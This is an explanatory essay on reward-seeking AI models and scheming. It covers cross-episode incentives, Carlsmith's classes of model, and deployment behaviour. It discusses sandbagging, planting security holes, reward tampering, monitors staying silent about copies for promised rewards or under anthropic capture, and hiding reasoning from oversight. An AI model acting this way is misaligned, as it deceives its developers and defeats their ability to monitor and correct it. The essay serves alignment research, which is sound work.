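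The proposed remedy, context swapping, switches each learner to a different copy of the environment after every move. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner comes next, so cooperation no longer helps a learner outscore its rivals. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to near its original level, although up to 20% remained with ten learners and an interval of one move. Context swapping didn't work well on the news site. It would also do little to discourage a model that already cared about reward for every copy of itself, because some copy would still collect the benefit.

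### How later reward can get into training

Language model developers use outer loops too, if only by training several versions and keeping the best. Carlsmith imagines a developer who has a thousand agents play 100 games of StarCraft each, then keeps the one that does best in the last game. This favors any agent that sacrifices earlier games to do better in the last. He expects such loops to exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent in many cases. The sacrifice also has to affect the score the developer uses to choose, which it can't do if every rollout starts in a fresh environment and leaves nothing behind.

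Later reward can also enter through the estimate of how much an action is worth. Many algorithms credit an action at time $t$ with its return,

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and $\gamma$ discounts later reward, as in value iteration. Some algorithms replace the later terms with a prediction. The sum should stop at the end of the episode. If it runs on into the next one, with $\gamma$ now discounting from one episode to the next, the investment in the earlier example is worth $-1+3\gamma$. This is positive whenever $\gamma$ is above one third.

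Some researchers now deliberately extend credit across attempts to teach language models to explore. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains agents on a series of attempts and credits earlier attempts with reward from later ones, using a separate discount factor. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) describes an option in which some attempts get no reward of their own, so the update depends entirely on rewards from the others. *MAGE* (2026) rewards each attempt by its improvement over the previous one, so a poor attempt makes the next reward larger.

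These papers call each attempt an episode, but by Carlsmith's definition the incentivized episode is the whole series. Such training directly teaches a model to give up reward now for reward later, but only within the series.

However, exploration is not good evidence that a model cares about later reward. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) found that agents in simple tasks still explored when training gave later episodes no weight, as long as the same tasks kept coming up and the agents had enough memory.

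Memory lets a model affect later episodes. The agent in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), for instance, keeps the transcripts of all its earlier episodes on a task in its context. A shared folder could serve much the same purpose. Neither changes which reward the update uses, so a note that lowers the current episode's reward by 1 and raises a later episode's by 3 still becomes rarer if each episode gets its own update. But notes might spread a motive without any update. According to *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, an essay on LessWrong, notes could help turn a model that cares about its current reward into one that also cares about later reward, because the two motives are so similar.

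Learning during deployment can make episodes much longer. If a company updated a model using clients' results six months after they took the model's advice, the episode would last six months. Deployment can also narrow what each copy of a model is rewarded for. According to the LessWrong essay, several copies are likely to work on the same code, with each getting reward for its own part. A copy that neglected its own part to help another would lose reward, so training would make such help less likely.

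### What training leaves alone

If none of these routes is available, the updates don't select for concern about later reward, but they also don't remove it as long as it doesn't lower reward in the current episode. Two models that behave identically in training get the same reward, even if one of them would give up 1 unit of reward now to gain 3 in a later episode.

Carlsmith gives the example of a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem. The model might want the problem solved eventually, not necessarily within the five minutes. Usually the best way to achieve this is to work on the problem, which also earns the reward. Training penalises the longer-term goal only if it leads the model to do something else, such as spend its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century.

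Even when such a goal lowers reward, training may be slow to remove it. Suppose half of a model's rollouts involve concern for later reward, and in one in a thousand of those, the concern makes the model give up 1 unit of reward. The reward gap is then −0.001, and by the earlier formula, the share of rollouts with this concern would take about 108,000 average updates to fall from 50% to 1%. Developers could speed this up by offering the model more chances to trade current reward for later reward. If the concern made the model give up 1 unit in one in ten of those rollouts, the fall would take about 1,080 updates. Carlsmith recommends this kind of training, but warns that it may fail once a model understands that it is being trained, because the model could turn down the trade to protect its goal.

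An experiment at Google DeepMind illustrates the difference between removing an incentive and creating an opposing one. David Lindner, one of the researchers, described it in an interview with Daniel Filan. A model wrote tests for a coding problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both steps taught it to write trivial tests, such as one with an empty list and an expected answer of 0, followed by code that always returned 0. When the researchers stopped counting the code's reward toward the test-writing step, the model stopped using this strategy.

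Filan pointed out that correct but trivial tests should score as well as thorough ones if the grader checks only correctness. Lindner agreed that the result would then depend on what the model tended to do at the start. He thought the language model grading the tests probably also scored thorough ones higher, which would have discouraged trivial tests. The researchers did not try a grader that rewarded correctness alone. Cutting the link to later reward removed a reason to write trivial tests, but it may not have been enough without the grader's scoring.

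Keeping episodes separate therefore has a drawback. A model has few chances to act on a concern for later reward, but the concern also rarely makes it lose reward. According to the LessWrong essay, training on episodes that affect one another but have separate rewards would select against this concern. Suppose a model finds a loophole in a grader, and a later episode rewards it for honestly reporting what it did. If the model wants to use the loophole again, it might hide it so that the developers don't fix it. It would then lose reward for the false report, which would make it less likely to hide loopholes in the future.

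The essay adds that later reward is an especially tempting goal during training because it is easy to obtain. A model whose goal was to fill the world with paperclips could do little toward it in a training episode, so it would have less reason to take risks. According to the essay, current training seems to put little pressure on models to lose concern for later reward, but this will probably change as developers train more models to work together. That pressure could teach a model to hide its concern for a while instead of losing it.

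### Does wanting reward come with a time limit?

If training doesn't determine a model's time horizon, the horizon depends largely on what the model already understands by reward. Carlsmith thinks goals have no time limit by default, and that making a model indifferent to everything after a certain point takes extra work. Reward might be a partial exception, since a score usually belongs to a particular attempt. The version of o3 that wrote it cared only about its grade for the current conversation seems to have understood reward this way.

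But a model that wants "my reward" also needs some idea of who "me" is. The LessWrong essay points out that pretraining text tends to refer to an AI system by a single name, as though all its copies were one individual. Companies may strengthen this impression by training a model to have a consistent character. The model could then count every copy's reward as its own.

The essay cites weak evidence that a model can learn concern for later episodes. When asked to write instructions for a program that detects reward hacking, a model that researchers had built to hack its rewards reasoned about how to subtly weaken the instructions, although the program would not check that episode. The model may have been protecting future rewards, but it could also have learned a general dislike of detectors. As evidence against such concern, the essay reports that Claude 4.6 Opus sometimes expresses concern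 about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the single copy having that conversation.

A model that cares only about the current episode still has to work out where the episode ends. If training taught it to finish tasks within 100 clicks, it has learned a limit in clicks, which may not correspond to a fixed number of hours or days. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes it more likely that a model's goals will extend beyond the episode. A model could also regard its entire deployment as one long episode, which would give it far more time to act.

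A model that cares about its reward for only one episode could still want to influence what happens after that episode ends. Carlsmith imagines a model that wants the number recorded for its current episode never to be changed. This would give it a reason to keep control of the database that stores the number indefinitely. He therefore warns developers to be careful about editing old rewards.

The essay tentatively estimates a 55% chance that a near-future reward-seeker would care only about the current episode, and a 45% chance that it would care about later ones too. It gives the first slightly higher odds because some interaction between training episodes seems likely and models' sense of who they are seems easy to change. These estimates are judgements, and the essay proposes studying how strongly pretraining and character training each suggest a wider or narrower idea of reward.

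## When would a reward-seeker become a schemer?

To become a schemer, a reward-seeker must also have a goal that extends beyond the current episode and believe that scoring well now will give it the influence to pursue that goal. The goal can still be reward. A model that only wants as much reward as possible, indefinitely, is a schemer if it behaves well because bad scores might get it retrained or replaced.

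Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance that a model would be a schemer if it is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its own training, and has had reinforcement learning on long and varied real-world tasks. He says this is a gut estimate, and most of his study is about what should raise or lower it.

### Four kinds of model that score well

Carlsmith sorts models that do well in training into four classes. For a model trained to write correct functions, they would look like this:

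- A "training saint" wants what the grader is there to reward, which is correct functions.
- A "misgeneralized non-training-gamer" wants something that happened to go along with correctness, such as functions that look like the ones in textbooks.
- A "reward-on-the-episode seeker" wants the score for the current episode.
- A schemer wants the score because of what it will lead to later.

Real models may well mix these motives. Carlsmith asks whether a mixed model schemes enough to be dangerous in the way a pure schemer is.

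### Why the limit to one episode matters

Suppose developers tell a model that they will retrain it next week. A schemer has a reason to resist, because retraining could ruin its whole plan. A model that cares only about today's score loses nothing, because its episode ends before the retraining. It has a reason to resist only if someone might shut it down or alter it before it is scored.

The same reasoning applies to joining a takeover. Carlsmith points out that if no takeover will be feasible for six months and the episode is shorter than that, a reward-on-the-episode seeker gains nothing by helping to prepare one. It would even inform on other AI systems if that raised its score.

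A reward-seeker also has no reason to hide what it can do. Carlsmith imagines developers asking a model to hack into a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. They couldn't do this themselves, but can see whether the banana appears and reward the model accordingly. A reward-seeker tries its best, while a schemer might fail on purpose to conceal its abilities. Carlsmith worries most about "early undermining", in which a model too weak to escape works against human control anyway, for example by planting security holes in its developer's code. The schemer usually gives up some reward by doing this and risks exposure, so a very cautious one might not try it, and would then be about as safe as a reward-seeker for the time being.

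A reward-seeker also has less incentive to cooperate with copies of itself. Developers may use one copy of a model to monitor another. According to Redwood Research, a monitor whose only goal is its own score has little reason to cover for the copy it watches, because it gains nothing if that copy succeeds and could lose reward for staying silent if the transcript turns out to be a training example. This protection fails once attacks become too subtle for developers to recognise, because reporting them then earns nothing. The other copy might also persuade the monitor that it will reward it after taking over, since providing that reward would take very few resources.

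### Two routes to a longer goal

Carlsmith describes two ways a model could come to care about what happens after the episode. This goal could develop for reasons unrelated to playing for the score, or training could favour it because it makes the model play for the score.

For the first route, Carlsmith imagines an AI scientist that understands its training but doesn't yet aim at reward. Its goals keep shifting until it wants to understand as much of the universe as it can. It then works out that good scores will keep it around to do so. A long-term goal like this could arise because most goals have no built-in time limit, or because the model reflects on what it wants. It might start with a mix of impulses and settle on one overriding aim when it thinks them over, as some people come to care about the far future through moral philosophy. Carlsmith gives this comparison little weight because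 many reflective people still care mainly about the near term. He suspects that the many people in AI alignment who care about the far future find this outcome more natural than they should. He does expect long-term goals to be more likely if developers train models on long projects, such as making money for a company over a year.

A reward-seeker could become a schemer if it also has a weak long-term goal. Redwood Research's essay argues that the model might settle on the long-term goal when it reflects, because wanting reward now gives it little reason to make sure it still wants reward later. Wanting reward also gives little guidance in unfamiliar situations. For example, it is unclear what a model that wants a high score would do if it fully controlled the scoring or had the resources of other stars.

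The second route starts from a model whose goal somewhat lowers its reward. Suppose a research assistant has learned to follow its curiosity within each episode, and this sometimes lowers its score. Training could raise the score by making the assistant care about its task or about reward. But it could also make the assistant want to satisfy its curiosity over all time. The assistant would then score higher because it would see that it has to score well now to satisfy its curiosity later. Because so many long-term goals would have this effect, one of them may be the easiest for training to reach.

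The main difficulty is that gradient descent makes tiny changes and can follow a path only if the small steps along it raise reward. Making the assistant's curiosity last slightly longer probably doesn't make it scheme. Carlsmith gives the example of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, and finds it hard to see how a tiny adjustment to his synapses could make him devote himself to the distant future. The change would be easier if a model stored its goal separately from its planning ability, so that training could replace the goal and leave the planning alone. Carlsmith doubts that human minds work this way, and thinks models' minds may not either. He still doesn't rule out a change by small steps, since people have also had the intuition that evolution couldn't produce eyes that way.

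This second route mostly doesn't apply to reward-seekers. A model that already aims at its score, and is good at getting it, would earn no extra reward by adopting a longer-term goal. If such a model becomes a schemer, the cause is more likely to be reflection, a broader idea of whose reward counts, or a change in what developers select for.

### Would scheming work?

A long-term goal leads to scheming only if scoring well now is a good way to pursue it. Let $s_1$ be the probability that the goal survives training if the model plays for the score, and $s_0$ the probability that it survives if the model doesn't. Let $e$ be the probability that a surviving goal later gains power, $V$ the value of that power to the model, and $c$ the cost of playing along. In this simple version, scheming pays if

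$$(s_1-s_0)\,e\,V>c$$

If $s_1$ is 50%, $s_0$ is 10% and $e$ is 5%, the model has to value the power more than 50 times as much as what it gives up to pursue it. A model that wants to fill the universe with paperclips could easily value power that much, while one that wants five paperclips by this afternoon is much less likely to. A model that cares only about the current episode places no value on power that arrives afterwards, so $V$ is zero and the model has no reason to give up anything for that power.

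Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt that $s_1$ is high. He imagines stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine adjusts his brain to make him a better bricklayer. He might end up obsessed with bricks, or at least preferring different charities. He also credits Katja Grace with the point that once a model schemes, it behaves the same whichever long-term goal it has, so training doesn't hold the goal in place and it could drift into a different one.

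The value of $e$ is also uncertain. If GPT-6 were too weak to escape but GPT-8 would be strong enough, GPT-6 would have to influence GPT-7's goals, and GPT-7 would then have to influence GPT-8's, all while people were watching. But a model's exact goal may not need to survive. Later models might have similar goals anyway, or might return the help that earlier models gave them. A model might also want AI systems in general to gain power. Some of these possibilities require quite particular goals, which weakens the claim that almost any long-term goal leads to scheming.

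### Many goals, but extra work

That claim underlies what Carlsmith calls the counting argument. A training saint and a reward-on-the-episode seeker each have to want one fairly specific thing. A schemer can want paperclips, staples, happiness or nearly anything else, as long as the goal covers a long enough period. So among models that score well, schemers seem to far outnumber the others.

Carlsmith takes this count only as a reason to treat scheming as a serious possibility. He doesn't conclude that training probably produces a schemer, because training may favour one class over another regardless of size. Even if there were $2^{100}$ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, 100 updates that each ruled out half the remaining goals would cancel the advantage.

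The extra reasoning that schemers have to do could work against them. A schemer has to reason from its real goal to the conclusion that it should score well, and keep checking whether it is time to stop cooperating. In a rough calculation, Carlsmith supposes that a network can do 10,000 sequential steps for each input and that deciding to play along takes ten of them, or 0.1%. The saving from a simpler goal looks much smaller. He estimates that a concept like honesty takes up at most a millionth of a large model's parameters, and any well-informed model has to represent that concept anyway.

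If losing 0.1% of its steps lowered a schemer's mean reward by 0.001, scheming would become rarer as slowly as concern for later reward did in the earlier example with the same gap. The pressure against scheming could therefore exist but act too slowly to matter. It disappears if the model can store the conclusion "score well" in its notes or as a habit, because the model then doesn't need to repeat the reasoning.

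Carlsmith also asks whether a schemer would be as good at its work. He compares two workers on a factory farm, an animal-rights advocate who took the job to earn money for animal charities and a man who loves every part of the work. The advocate will probably do the job worse, however hard he tries, because his skills aren't separate from his compassion. But spies work successfully for governments they despise, so this handicap isn't inevitable. Much of what a model does well may be habit, and habits can serve a distant goal as long as the model can override them when the goal requires it. Carlsmith suspects that this makes scheming somewhat more demanding than being a training saint, which has no hidden plan to check its good habits against.

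### From passing a test to holding power

The behavioural selection model that Mallen and Shlegeris proposed puts these possibilities on a causal graph. Part of it can be simplified to a chain:

code that passes the tests → a high score → an update that strengthens the pattern behind the code → influence on the deployed model → long-term power

The motives differ in where their goals fall on the graph. Fitness-seekers want influence on the deployed model, or something just before it, such as a high score. Schemers want something that comes after the influence, and pursue the influence as a means to it. The third family, which Mallen and Shlegeris call kludges, consists of mixtures of narrower drives toward things earlier on the graph, such as hard-coding an answer or flattering the user. Together, these drives happen to earn high scores.

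A schemer has to remember that good scores are only a means to its goal, and that it should stop pursuing them if they no longer help. Redwood Research's essay argues that the model never needs the second thought during training, so that thought might disappear, leaving a model that pursues selection for its own sake. Reinforcement could therefore turn a schemer into a fitness-seeker, as well as a fitness-seeker into a schemer.

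The essay's main point is that reward is only one thing a fitness-seeker could want.

| Model | What it pursues | Over what span | Would it misbehave openly for a high score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return-on-the-action seeker | The reward credited to its current action | One action | Yes |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | The score for the current episode | One episode | Yes |
| Deployment influence-seeker | Being the pattern that does the work in deployment | Until deployment ends | No |
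| Schemer | A goal that influence would serve | Possibly decades or more | Probably not |

The last column assumes that the model believes the offer. A return-on-the-action seeker behaves just like a reward-on-the-episode seeker when one score at the end of the episode applies to every action. Otherwise, it may be safer, because taking over with a single action is nearly impossible and it has less reason to use one action to help another. According to the essay, this is not very reassuring, since a few actions that gained control of the reward could easily reward the rest in return.

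Other variants are less clear-cut. A model's main goal might be that nothing ever looks wrong to its developers. Another model might think of itself as a helpful assistant but have learned to assume that users want whatever earns reward.

Any of these models could be dangerous without being a schemer. A reward-seeker might take control of the system that computes its score if an episode gave it enough time and access. An influence-seeker may do nothing alarming while developers can still replace it. But once it could confidently take power from humanity, doing so would permanently prevent anyone from replacing it.

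### One habit, two readings

A coding model might learn to think "What will the tests check?" before it writes any code. One version might think about the tests "because I want to score well now", and another "because I want to persist". When asked for a median function, both would write whatever code they expect to pass the tests.

Developers then run an honesty test like the one described earlier, credibly offering the model the highest possible score if it deletes the user's files in a sealed test environment. The first version deletes the files, while the second gives up the score to leave them intact. When each version monitors a misbehaving copy of itself, the first reports the copy, but the second might stay silent because a report could get both it and the copy withdrawn.

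As described so far, the second version could be an influence-seeker that wants only to remain in use. It becomes a schemer if it wants to remain in use to achieve a later goal, such as high scores for all future copies. A schemer asked to prepare training data for its successor would have a reason to include examples that would give the successor the same goal.

The developers' response to the test could turn the first version into the second. Suppose they penalise every rollout in which the model accepts the offer. If the first version accepts 95% of the time and the second 5%, the second has a reward gap of 0.9 in its favour. By the earlier formula, it would need about 120 average updates to grow from 1% of rollouts to half. A model that declines because deleting a user's files is wrong would gain just as quickly as one that declines out of caution, so much depends on which was more common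 beforehand. Carlsmith similarly warns that training against the results of such tests might teach a reward-seeker to tamper with its reward only when it thinks nobody will find out.

According to Redwood Research's essay, developers would face this problem under pressure. If training keeps producing models that visibly misbehave, a company can deploy one anyway, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind its competitors. Training harder may leave it with an influence-seeker or a schemer that no longer shows those signs. On this account, people notice the misalignment at some stage, but they want the AI's labour too much to stop.

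A small long-term motive might not show up in the tests. A model motivated mostly by its score would still take the developers' offer, and so look like an ordinary reward-seeker. But when it could insert a flaw into safety research while barely lowering its score, the small motive might be enough to make it do so.

### A longer goal or a different character?

The best-known experiment on what reward hacking can lead to is *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Emergent misalignment is when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes how such an experiment works. Researchers first train a model on text containing facts about reward hacks, then run reinforcement learning in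 environments that it can hack, and the model reliably learns to exploit the reward. The paper takes the timing of the changes as evidence that learning to hack changes the model's behaviour broadly, in addition to teaching it a new skill.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave their model standard alignment training. According to the summary in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the model behaved safely on chat-like prompts but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, which involve using tools over many steps.

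That difference might suggest a schemer that behaves well when it expects to be checked. But ordinary learning could also explain it, if the alignment training mostly covered chats and didn't carry over to other work.

Two changes to the procedure are more informative. In one, the researchers used documents like those in pretraining to break the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals*, this eliminated the emergent misalignment. The other is a form of inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions ask for or permit the unwanted behaviour, so a model that hacks is following instructions. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* reports that this kind of intervention also reduced the misalignment caused by reward hacking.

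Neither change reduces the reward for hacking. If the wider misbehaviour came from an interest in reward that had spread to later episodes, it is hard to see why it would matter how hacking is viewed. It would matter if the model draws conclusions about its own character from its behaviour. A model that has read that cheats are untrustworthy, and notices that it is cheating, may go on to behave like an untrustworthy AI in other ways. *Alignment midtraining for animals* interprets the results this way, as evidence that models learn characters from pretraining and adopt one that fits their later training.

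A later paper, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), reports that finetuning on synthetic documents does not prevent emergent misalignment from reward hacking, which seems to conflict with the first of the two results. Documents may work only if they change a model's associations deeply enough. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only in certain contexts. So a model that passes its tests after such an intervention may still misbehave elsewhere.

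The character explanation is still the better one for this experiment, but it doesn't rule out scheming. Untrustworthy AIs in fiction often want power and hide their intentions, so a model that adopts the role could also pick up a long-term goal. That would be a case of Carlsmith's first route, with the goal coming from stories and reward hacking only prompting the model to adopt the role. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites a warning from Evan Hubinger that the problem may become far worse when models start to think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because pretraining text is much more negative about such AIs.

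## What would a reward-seeker do in deployment, where no reward is computed?

Nobody will score a model for much of the time it is deployed. A model that simply wants a high score has no plan for that time, unlike a schemer, which sought good scores in training only as a means to carry out a plan afterward.

Suppose a charity asks an AI agent to find out whether a cheap filter removes lead from drinking water. Ten of the agent's twelve batches of measurements show the filter working, but the other two suggest that it fails after a month. Explaining the difference would take hours of work. The charity can't check the analysis and won't rate it, and the developer will delete the transcript. In training, a language model graded similar reports from the agent, reading only the finished text and giving higher scores to tidy conclusions.

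No reward is computed when the agent works for the charity, so knowing that it wants reward doesn't tell us whether it will leave out the two awkward batches, as it would have done in training. During training, the agent could have learned to want the score its grader will give, the score it would get if somebody graded the work, or the approval of a competent judge. The first two goals lead to the same report on every task that has a grader, so no update can favour one over the other. The third also leads to that report whenever the grader is accurate. What the agent does for the charity depends on which goal it learned, and Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that this may be unclear even to the agent.

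### Deployment that still has a score

A lot of deployment involves scores. A developer might grade a random sample of real conversations and train on them, so any conversation could earn a reward. Redwood Research thinks companies are reasonably likely to train on real usage, because sloppy work makes a model less useful. If they do, a reward-seeker would still have reward to pursue in deployment, and less reason to rethink its goals.

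This kind of training has its own risks. It mostly removes the faults that developers notice. An agent that maintains the training code could alter it to reinforce its own habits. And if the update reinforces each action according to how much it contributed to the success of the whole deployment, the model may come to treat the deployment as one long episode. Copies of the model that would otherwise have pursued their own scores might then work together against human control.

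A monitor or a user can also judge a model's work without any training following from it. Whether a reward-seeker cares about such a judgement depends on what it takes reward to be. A model that wants approval would care about a user's thumbs-up, while one that wants the number used in its next training update would care about a monitor's verdict only if that verdict could lead to training. Models can also be wrong about their situation. According to Højmark and colleagues, the written reasoning of current models suggests that they sometimes misjudge whether a grader is present or what it rewards.

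The charity's agent has no monitor, no ratings and no later training. There are several things it might do.

### Carrying on by habit

The agent might omit the two batches out of habit, because its reports in training usually ended tidily. It needs no belief about grading to do this, and it wouldn't count as a reward-seeker on this task. Researchers could test for such a habit by telling the agent that an expert will reward full disclosure of contrary data. If the agent believes them and still omits the batches, it is probably acting from habit.

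Habits depend on cues, so they may not carry over to every deployment. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, and penalised it for answering them in plain form. On new requests written as maths, the share of seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. It barely rose on requests written plainly or as stories. The model often seemed to treat the maths version as an ordinary optimisation problem. A habit of writing tidy reports might similarly appear only when a request looks like the ones used in training.

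### Acting as if somebody will grade the work

The agent might instead think about its grader, as it did in training. It may suspect that the charity is fictional or that the developer will keep the transcript after all.

An agent that wants nothing except reward will try to score well even if it only slightly suspects that somebody will grade its report. Let $c$ be the probability it gives to being graded, and $R(a)$ the score it would then expect for action $a$. Its expected reward is $cR(a)$. If its choice doesn't affect $c$, the same action maximizes expected reward whether $c$ is 90% or 0.1%.

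The probability matters more when the agent has other motives. Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of model. A "conditioning" model acts on the possibility that it is in training, however strong the evidence against it. A "non-conditioning" model gives reward less weight as that possibility becomes less likely. Suppose leaving out the batches would raise the agent's score by 0.3 if somebody graded the report, but the agent also wants to help the charity, and the omission sets that goal back by 0.1 on the same scale. The conditioning agent leaves them out, while the non-conditioning agent does so only if $0.3c$ is greater than 0.1, which means it thinks the chance of grading is above one in three.

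Training gives conditioning models some advantage, because a non-conditioning model will slack off whenever it mistakes a training task for real work. But Redwood Research points out that this pressure may be weak. If the agent was never more than 80% sure during training that it was in deployment, training never tested what it does when it is 99% sure.

A model that acts as if it is being graded could still produce poor research. According to Redwood Research, it would typically guess how someone might check its work and try to do well on those checks. The charity's agent could add an impressive statistical test that any reader would notice, and skip the hours of work on the two batches. Redwood Research worries most about this in AI safety research, where mistakes are hard to detect. Research on making AI more capable suffers less because experiments and benchmarks soon expose much of the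 bad work.

A model may write a shoddy report because training gave it little feedback on how to do such research well, or because it isn't trying, so a shoddy report alone isn't enough to identify the motive. Better evidence of reward-seeking would be reports that change with the model's beliefs about what its likely grader checks, but stay the same as researchers make grading seem less and less likely.

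### Imagining a better grader

A third agent might aim for what a good grader would reward if there were one. It believes that a score is supposed to measure how good the work is, and that this standard applies even when nobody is measuring. If it imagines the grader as a statistician with access to all the data, it will investigate the two batches. The charity would then get the report it wanted, though the model would still be aiming to satisfy a judge.

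The danger comes from which judge the agent imagines. The second agent imagines the grader it would probably have met in training, including its blind spots. The third imagines a better judge, but that judge could still value publishable results over accurate ones. Researchers could distinguish the two agents by giving both the same facts about the training grader's blind spots, since only the second should start exploiting them.

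Developers could use this kind of imagination. Redwood Research suggests that if a model has learned to trust descriptions of rewards in its prompt, describing a new standard there might redirect its work without further training. It recommends keeping such descriptions honest, at least in one trusted part of the prompt. A developer could be tempted to lie after training, since the model would no longer receive updates that could make it distrust the description. But agents that share notes or learn during deployment would probably find out.

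### Falling back on other motives

If the agent concludes that its work won't be scored, its other motives have more influence. This could improve its work. Redwood Research suggests that a slightly virtuous model of the non-conditioning kind might do better safety research once it believes it is outside training. The charity's agent might investigate the two batches simply because it wants people to have safe water. But an agent with a small desire for power would also be freer to act on it.

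The result depends on which motives survive reinforcement learning. Before the maths experiment, Khursheed and colleagues had trained other copies of gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution, which included instructions to avoid harm and never game an evaluation. In a separate experiment, they trained the original model and some of the constitution-trained ones in coding environments that rewarded hacks. All of them learned to hack on new coding tasks. But on short writing tasks with an exploitable grading rule, the constitution-trained models still hacked less often than the original did after the same training. So some of a model's earlier character can survive on tasks unlike the ones that eroded it. But the models were told how their writing would be graded, so these results don't show what a model does when it expects no grade.

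The agent might also have no clear motive to fall back on and start to reflect on what it wants. Redwood Research considers this highly unpredictable. If even one copy arrives at an ambitious long-term goal, it could spread that goal through memory files or other channels the copies share. The motives of a copy that escapes monitoring are even less clear. It probably expects no training, so it is unclear why it would keep helping the copy that launched it, or do anything in particular. Redwood Research thinks it may still help out of habit, or because the first copy planned for this.

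A reward-seeker that falls back on other motives when it expects no reward should behave differently as it becomes more convinced that nobody will grade it. Its work could get better or worse, so researchers would need to look for any change, not only misbehaviour.

### Looking for a score elsewhere

The agent may believe it can still get a score. It could press the charity for a rating, look for the developer's logging system, or, if it thinks such a score would count, write a high score into a file itself. Efforts to get a score that go beyond what the task needs would be evidence of this belief.

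A more troubling version is an agent that misbehaves to get its transcript selected for training. The usual update rule discourages this if the misbehaviour scores badly. Suppose a developer grades and trains on 1% of routine reports but half of all reports that raise an alarm. A routine report scores 0.8 and a false alarm scores 0.2. If the agent raises false alarms half the time, the average score in the sample is about 0.21. The advantage, which is the score minus this average, is about −0.01 for each false alarm and +0.59 for each routine report. The sample contains fifty times as many false alarms, but each routine report's advantage is fifty times as large in magnitude, so the two kinds contribute equally to making false alarms less likely.

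In general, let $p$ be the probability of a false alarm, $s_1$ and $s_0$ the shares of false alarms and routine reports that enter the sample, $R_1$ and $R_0$ their scores, and $s$ the share of all reports that enter it. The average push on the tendency to raise false alarms is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,s_1s_0\,(R_1-R_0)}{s}$$

The sampling rates affect the speed of the change but not its direction, as long as the sample's average score is subtracted from each score. With raw scores, false alarms would become more common here because they supply so many more positive scores. If a bid for attention doesn't change the score, such as a polite request for feedback, training doesn't make it more or less common.

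This protection works only while the developer controls the scoring and keeps training. Redwood Research thinks even a model with a modest goal might eventually take that control by force, if doing so seemed more reliable than trusting people to keep giving it what it wants.

### Rewards from people and machines that don't yet have power

Somebody other than the developer could also offer reward, or seem likely to provide it later. The incentive would be strongest in high-stakes work. For example, the developer might use a copy of the agent as a monitor, and the monitor might see another AI system insert a security hole that would help that system escape human control. Reporting the hole should earn a good score now, but staying silent might earn a reward from whoever ends up in charge.

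The reward could come from three kinds of actor. A human adversary, such as a group trying to seize control of the developer's systems, could promise to reward any copy that helps. A misaligned AI could make the same promise through hidden messages or shared memory, and deliver the reward after taking over. The developers could promise to reward loyalty, and a monitor that expects them to stay in control would have reason to believe that promise. Redwood Research thinks an AI's promise would probably be credible once it looked capable of taking over.

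Redwood Research thinks it plausible, though quite uncertain, that such rewards could influence a model even if nobody communicates with it. The monitor could reason that whoever gains power will want their helpers to have had a reason to help, and will use a few resources to reward them afterwards. The winner might find the monitor's stored transcript, give it a high reward and train the monitor on it.

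The winner could also use what Redwood Research calls anthropic capture, running many simulations of the monitor's situation and rewarding the simulated monitors that stay silent. A monitor today can't be sure it isn't in one of these simulations. Suppose it assigns a 1% chance to such a winner running 1,000 simulations. If it weights each possible future by the number of monitors in its position, it should be about 91% confident that it is in a simulation. If it first estimates how likely each future is, and only then which monitor it is within that future, it should be about 1% confident. Philosophers disagree about which method is right, and nobody knows which one a model would use.

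A winner may also have no reason to follow through once it has won. This is a version of Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in which a stranded traveller promises to pay a driver for a lift, but has nothing to gain from paying once they reach town. Redwood Research raises the problem for cooperation between actions within a single episode. Its reply, which also applies here, is that following through takes so little that even slight goodwill would be enough.

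Training on immediate scores doesn't rule out an interest in offers of distant reward, just as it doesn't rule out concern for later episodes. If no training task includes a believable offer of this kind, no update can discourage the model from accepting one.

Redwood Research suggests several countermeasures, none of which looks dependable:

- Developers could give the model most of what it wants for as long as it appears to cooperate, so that it gains little from backing anyone else. Redwood Research calls this satiation and considers it speculative. It could make the model less useful or give more influence to any ambitious goals it has, and it wouldn't work indefinitely as models improve.
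- Developers could persuade the model that they will stay in control. If that isn't true, the false belief could spoil the model's strategic advice, so Redwood Research would mainly consider this for monitors.
- Developers could train the model to respond only to incentives that they provide, for example with imaginary offers from outsiders. But if they reward refusal, a model that wants reward from anyone would also refuse the imaginary offers.
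- Developers could watch the model's reasoning for thoughts about outside rewards and block them or train against them. Training against them could teach the model to keep such thoughts out of view.

Redwood Research also suggests that developers avoid storing monitors' transcripts, so that nobody can reward those transcripts later. This doesn't prevent anthropic capture, but developers lose little by doing it, because they can generate new monitor transcripts from the same situation when they need training data.

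The best reason to doubt the threat is that a model whose goal was shaped by immediate scores may not respond to remote ones. All the rewards in training arrived soon after the model acted, so "my reward" may mean only the score for the current task. Redwood Research accepts that monitors might disregard anything that comes later.

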